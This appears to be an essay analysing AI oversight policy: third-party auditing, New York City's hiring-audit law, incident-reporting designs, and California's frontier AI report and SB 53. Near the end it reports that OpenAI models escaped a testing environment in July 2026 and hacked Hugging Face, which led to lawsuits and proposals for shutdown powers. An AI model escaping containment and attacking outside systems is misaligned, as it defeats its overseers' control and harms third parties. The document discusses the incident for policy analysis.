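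Auditors also need standards to audit against. Financial auditors have standards for how companies report their finances and for how to check those reports, but AI auditors have few of either kind. If a law requires only that a system not discriminate, two honest auditors may measure different things and reach opposite conclusions. Clear rules help but don't guarantee agreement. In one study, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation.

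Standards take a long time to write. Federal researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first standard for it came out in 1986. Sending one engineer to standards meetings can cost a company more than $300,000 a year, so large companies are likely to have the most influence. A faster option is to check whether a company follows its own internal rules, as some cybersecurity audits do, but this only helps if the rules are good.

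Companies can also limit what an auditor sees. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit. According to Guha and colleagues, the company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and it showed the report only to people who signed a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics, which also sells hiring software, advertised an audit by a neutral third party after framing the questions the auditors would ask. It also hired a political strategy firm to lobby for the New York City law that requires audits of hiring software.

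### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Even an auditor with full access has a reason to go easy on a client who can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that were required to have their pollution audited. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment there. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supports impact evaluations.

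The researchers left 240 plants to choose and pay their own auditors as before. They assigned each of the other 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of these auditors' results. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the limit. The plants then cut their pollution. This result matters most for the argument about AI, because it means honest audits changed the plants' behavior as well as the accuracy of the reports.

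Guha and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that auditors are more truthful when the company isn't paying them. But the researchers introduced random assignment, fixed fees, rechecks and bonuses together, so a law that changed only who pays auditors might do less. Rechecking was also fairly easy, since a second inspector could measure the same smoke. Someone could similarly recalculate the hiring rates in a bias audit from the original records. A claim that a frontier model is safe would be much harder to recheck, because experts still disagree about what to measure.

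### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has tested many of these worries. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. For each race and sex group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares selection rates as the 80 percent rule does.

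The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no passing score, though other discrimination laws still apply. Guha and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the law relies on the 80 percent rule to decide whether a tool discriminates.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can tell how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no report may not use a tool the law covers. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence, and employers decide for themselves whether they do. Two companies could therefore use identical software and have different duties.

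Employers also have a reason not to publish their ratios. A bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the fines for not publishing. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for those fines at $547,500 a year.

The audits that employers did publish were often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find by early November 2024. Some didn't use real applicants, and at least one auditor filled in fake scores with a random number generator, so that audit could reveal nothing about the tool. The law also lets employers share an audit based on pooled data. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies that use HireVue seem to contain some of the same results, so a reader can't tell how the software treats applicants at any one company.

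Missing data was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men. The impact ratio for women is 0.9, above the 80 percent mark. Suppose 20 more applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to about 1.08.

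Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because it assigns every applicant with missing demographic data to one group at a time. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. Many of the audits therefore can't support vendors' reassuring claims, although they don't prove that the tools discriminate. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing.

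The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. That department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

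A shortage of experts doesn't fully explain this, because the department didn't consult the city's technology office when deciding whether employers had broken the law. The department has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

### Auditing the auditors

Despite such problems, Guha and colleagues wanted private auditors to do the work under government supervision, because the government would have too many systems to check and too few people who could check them if it did the auditing itself. They suggested paying auditors from a common pool and restricting the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they examine.

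They modeled the supervisor on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Firms that audit public companies must register with the board and follow its standards, and its inspectors check a selection of their audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the board. In 2022 the board inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed over 800 audits. Research in the United States and abroad has found that its inspections improved audit quality.

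Even so, the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected for 2022, the second yearly rise in a row. Some critics say this is because the board is too gentle with the firms, while the firms complain that it punishes technical slips. The inspected audits may not be typical. The figure is still sobering for AI, because financial auditors had detailed standards and had been under federal inspection for about two decades.

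The board has since become a less secure model. In 2025 it survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, forced out the board's chair, Erica Williams, and invited candidates for every seat, Soyoung Ho reported in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*. That December the board cut its 2026 budget by 9 percent to $362.1 million and its members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The SEC approved the cuts in January 2026. According to Gillison (2026), Atkins said that the cuts didn't detract from the board's mission and that fiscal discipline and effective regulation go together.

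On January 30 the SEC appointed four new board members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the large accounting firms the board inspects. In *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* (2026), the law firm Gunderson Dettmer expected the board's priorities to be friendlier to the industry.

None of this shows that inspections have become worse, and someone who has worked in auditing may be good at supervising it. But the same officials who can make such a board effective can also weaken it within a few months. The Stanford article does not discuss politics, which is a major omission here. An AI board would supervise a younger profession with fewer settled rules, so it would probably be easier to weaken.

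### Whether bad audits lead to better ones

Defenders of early audit laws can reply that every auditing profession started badly. Financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but American regulators standardized accounting only after the 1929 stock market crash, and Enron still happened decades later. If governments had waited for good standards, auditors would have had little practice to base them on. Wright and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the New York law as creating a market for auditors and a place to experiment with methods.

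This argument has some merit. The law led to at least 11 active auditing firms and enough published reports for Gerchick and colleagues to identify what was going wrong. They make the practical recommendation that employers file every audit with the regulator, which would publish them in one place and in one format. Employers would also have to keep old reports available, since some had replaced the previous year's report at the same web address.

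But practice alone did little to improve the audits themselves. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of the successors used the same auditor and the same type of data. With practice, auditors can also get better at giving clients the clean results they want. In Gujarat, audits improved when researchers changed the auditors' incentives and had someone recheck their work. A randomized trial with health inspectors found that training helps too. The case for starting with imperfect audits is much stronger when the law also gives the public access to them and funds someone to check them.

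Frontier developers would be easier to supervise in one respect, because there are so few that a small board could inspect every audit instead of a sample. But an auditor with only a handful of possible clients would have a strong incentive to keep each one, so it would matter even more who chooses and pays the auditor. Altman asked Congress for independent audits in 2023. Any law requiring them will have to settle whether a company like OpenAI can pick its own auditor, and whether it can decide which models and records the auditor sees.

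## Incident reporting and the 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy

The first recommendation in the 2023 brief was adverse event reporting, in which a government office collects reports of harm or dangerous behavior after a product is in use. The office can then learn about problems that auditors miss because nobody thought to look for them. Guha and colleagues wanted some reports to be mandatory and others voluntary. The reports would cover both actual harm, such as a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI system, and alarming behavior, such as a model generating a pathogen.

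They thought this needed relatively few staff and little new technology. The office would pass each report to an agency that already had authority over the problem. If no agency did, officials would have found a gap in the law and a real example to show Congress. The FDA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already collected reports this way.

### How the system would work

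Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence, Christie Lawrence and Daniel Ho turned the recommendation into a design in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). They use "known unknown" to mean how a model will behave in a hospital or a court, and "unknown unknown" to mean an ability or a use that nobody foresaw. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems, most of them for drugs, transport and computer security.

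Under the proposed design, the companies that develop the main models must report serious incidents, because they know the most about how their systems fail. Businesses that build on those models and members of the public may report voluntarily. Mandatory reporting initially covers a short list of severe incidents, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behavior by a model and security breaches. A central office receives all reports and forwards each one to the agency with the relevant expertise.

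Suppose a small company builds software on a large developer's model, and a hospital uses it to turn doctors' dictation into notes. After the developer updates the model, the software leaves a penicillin allergy out of one patient's notes. A nurse notices in time and files a voluntary report. The central office sends it to the FDA and finds two similar reports from clinics that use other products. A light registry of models shows that all three products run on the same model. The FDA can ask the developer what changed, and the developer can reverse the update. The office can also send an anonymized warning to other companies that use the model. If a patient had died, the developer itself would have had to report the death once it learned of it.

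The FDA could not tell from the three reports how common the error was. Three errors in 3,000 notes would be alarming, but three in 3 million might be fewer than human typists make. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that regulators need figures on how much people use a model before they can estimate a risk, but their design leaves open how to get those figures.

The history of drug regulation suggests why a country might want both testing and reporting. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety tests. In 1938 Congress made manufacturers show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 it also made them report bad reactions afterward, since trials miss some rare harms. But a partnership of academics and regulators called RADAR found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that both the trials and the FDA's routine collection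 of reports had missed. An AI office would probably also need investigators, either its own or outside ones, and could not rely only on the reports it receives.

### Silence, noise and lawsuits

Companies and users may not report incidents, even when reporting is mandatory. Some studies, for example, have found low compliance with rules on reporting vaccine reactions. Gailmard and colleagues answer that voluntary reports can fill in what developers leave out, and that clear criteria and an easy-to-use website make reporting more likely. These measures help when users can see the failure, but they do little when a model misbehaves inside the developer's company, where only employees would know.

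The opposite danger is that officials receive so many trivial reports that they miss the serious ones. To prevent this, the authors propose the short initial list, which officials would review regularly and lengthen as they learned more. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the aim of discovering unknown unknowns, because a short list can only include dangers that someone has already imagined. The approach therefore depends heavily on officials being able to change the list without waiting for a new law, as the authors recommend. They also concede that a list of severe events could draw scarce staff toward speculative harms and away from familiar ones such as bias.

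Companies also fear that reporting a failure could lead to a lawsuit. Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbor that would protect a company from punishment if it reports promptly and has not been willfully negligent. Their main precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots can report their own mistakes to it without losing their licenses, and Gailmard and colleagues credit it with a better safety culture.

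The aviation precedent is weaker for AI companies. Pilots, airlines and regulators all want to avoid the next crash, but an AI developer that reports an embarrassing failure may lose customers to a rival that kept quiet. Other reporting systems also differ in whom they protect. The FDA's drug system shields doctors who report voluntarily, while the vaccine system shields manufacturers as well. Legislators would have to decide which of these an AI developer resembles, and how much protection they can give without leaving injured people no one to sue.

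### From a veto to a report

California offered the first real chance to put these ideas into law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that had passed both chambers. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut the models down quickly. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

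That month Newsom also asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, to report on suitable guardrails. Their working group published a draft on March 18, 2025, received more than 60 comments, and issued the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17.

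Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were the co-leads, and Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer were the lead writers. The five senior advisors included Ho. Gailmard was one of 13 people in the "Writing and Editing Group," whose contributions "varied and included initial drafting, editorial review, and feedback analysis." The chapter on adverse event reporting closely resembles the paper she wrote with Spence, who was in the same group, but the report does not name the author of any chapter.

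Six of the eleven authors of the 2023 brief worked on the California report. Their advice had changed in several places.

| Subject | The 2023–24 work | The California report |
|---|---|---|
| Acting under uncertainty | Warns mainly against hurried rules | Warns against both hurry and delay |
| Public disclosure | Doubts that most people can use it | Wants much more of it, including about training data |
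| Outside checks | Private auditors under a government-supervised board | Legal protection for independent researchers, with no such board |
| Whistleblowers | No recommendation in the brief | Protection, perhaps for contractors too |
| Incident reports | Mandatory and voluntary | The same, with a narrow list at first |
| Compute thresholds | A poor measure of danger | At most a first filter |

### What the report advises

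Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any particular bill. They summarize their approach as "trust but verify," which means letting companies use their expertise but requiring them to show their evidence and let others check it.

Bommasani and colleagues define evidence broadly, including simulations, forecasts and the history of other industries as well as past harm. They point out that nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage. The 2023 paper cited the scare over synthetic biology, in which the feared disaster never came. The California report focuses instead on tobacco and oil companies, whose own researchers confirmed the harm while the companies publicly cast doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues say that they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies, but the change of examples matters because the tobacco story makes waiting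 for public proof look foolish. Neither set of cases can show whether the harms feared from AI will occur.

The June 2025 version of The California Report on Frontier AI Policy still advises policymakers to focus on the marginal risk from AI. It also includes new evidence added after the March draft, such as the finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

On transparency, the report relies on a 2024 index that scored large developers on how much they revealed. The developers averaged 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on how they reduced risks and only 15 percent on the effects of their models in use. Bommasani and colleagues want more published on all three, as well as on security and pre-release testing. Most consumers may never read this information, but journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice a harm. This is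 a fair reply to the earlier objection about unread labels, provided those groups have the time and money to read what is published.

They also want a safe harbor for outside researchers, who may now be banned or sued for testing a model without permission. Thousands of volunteers could then look for faults that a company's own staff would miss. A safe harbor would cost the state little, but unlike a mandatory audit, it would not require anyone to test a particular model before release.

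Whistleblowers can reveal some information that would otherwise never leave a company. Most existing whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or other legal violation. An employee who sees a company ignore its own safety policy may have no legal violation to report, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider also protecting people who report dangers in good faith.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy suggests that a developer that tests a model sufficiently and publishes a summary might be exempt from mandatory incident reporting. This could reward careful testing, but it is an odd exemption because the main reason to collect reports is that testing misses things. The report is also franker about cost than "The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" was in 2023. Running mandatory reporting of cyber incidents is estimated to cost CISA billions of dollars over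 ten years, though that system covers 16 sectors of the economy and only a few companies build frontier models.

Bommasani and colleagues advise deciding which developers a rule should cover by using a measure that fits the rule's purpose, such as the results of hacking tests for a rule about cyberattacks. They warn against relying on company size, because the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build an influential model.

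### Too weak or too strong

Bommasani and colleagues summarize the comments on the draft without naming the commenters, who came from universities, businesses and nonprofits in roughly similar numbers. Some thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing. Some worried about the cost of reporting incidents, and a few doubted that California had the expertise to oversee AI. Others wanted the report to go further, with precise definitions of an "adverse event" and specific instructions instead of general principles. Commenters also disagreed about compute thresholds, which some considered necessary and others wanted the report to reject more firmly.

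The demand for definitions was the most significant, because a principle such as "start narrow" binds no one until someone specifies what must be reported. Legislators did that a few months later.

### What reached the law

Wiener had a smaller bill, SB 53, in progress. In July 2025 he added provisions that drew on the report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill that September. The law's opening findings copy some of the report's sentences almost word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

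SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature thus combined two measures, training compute and revenue, that the report had warned against using alone. A small company with a very powerful model is exempt from the extra duties.

Every covered developer must publish a basic transparency report. Larger developers must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no standard for what these documents must contain. A developer must say whether and how it manages the risk, and can be held to its own promises.

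Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office also accepts reports from the public, so the law kept the mixed system that Gailmard and her co-authors favored. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may still share them with the federal government and other state agencies.

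The legislature did not require outside audits or protect independent researchers. Jason Winshell reported that lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying (*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025). He later found that late amendments had narrowed the group of whistleblowers the law protects (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

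The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies complied and would have to depend on tips and news reports. It quoted Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, worried that important findings could be overlooked among routine filings, because large developers must submit summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter even if nothing has changed. Both complaints may be right, since the state could collect many documents but verify few of them.

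### The first year and the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

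This does not discredit the idea of a short list. The list from Gailmard and colleagues included security breaches and malicious behavior, and they wanted regulators to learn from near misses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) also count events that could have caused harm but did not as incidents. California's short list left out most events in which nobody got hurt. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the European Union's AI Act did cover the hack, but cautions that it may not cover the next one.

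OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, and so may have broken the law (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). If the allegation is correct, the publication rules at least let outsiders check the company against its own promise. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the hack, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued the company in November over its safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

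In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to plan stronger rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, lists the resulting recommendations for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing from training through deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these proposals would presumably need legislation. They go well beyond the 2025 report and come much closer to the kind of advance control that the 2023 paper doubted government could manage.

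California has meanwhile passed two laws on auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. Moses describes SB 813 as a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and AB 1405 as a compulsory register of auditors from 2029.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53 that Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the law a "critical first step" but recommends that the government receive better information about serious incidents. Singer and Cuéllar helped produce the report that inspired the law, and Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, so the review is informed but not independent. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

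### Federal attempts to override the states

All of these laws will survive only if the federal government doesn't override them. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. But Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state rules for frontier AI. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump.

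A single national rule would spare developers from meeting several sets of requirements, but it could also override stronger state efforts, as weak federal cigarette rules did in the tobacco history in the California report. SB 53 offers a compromise on incident reporting by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules at least as strict as California's, which developers can follow instead.
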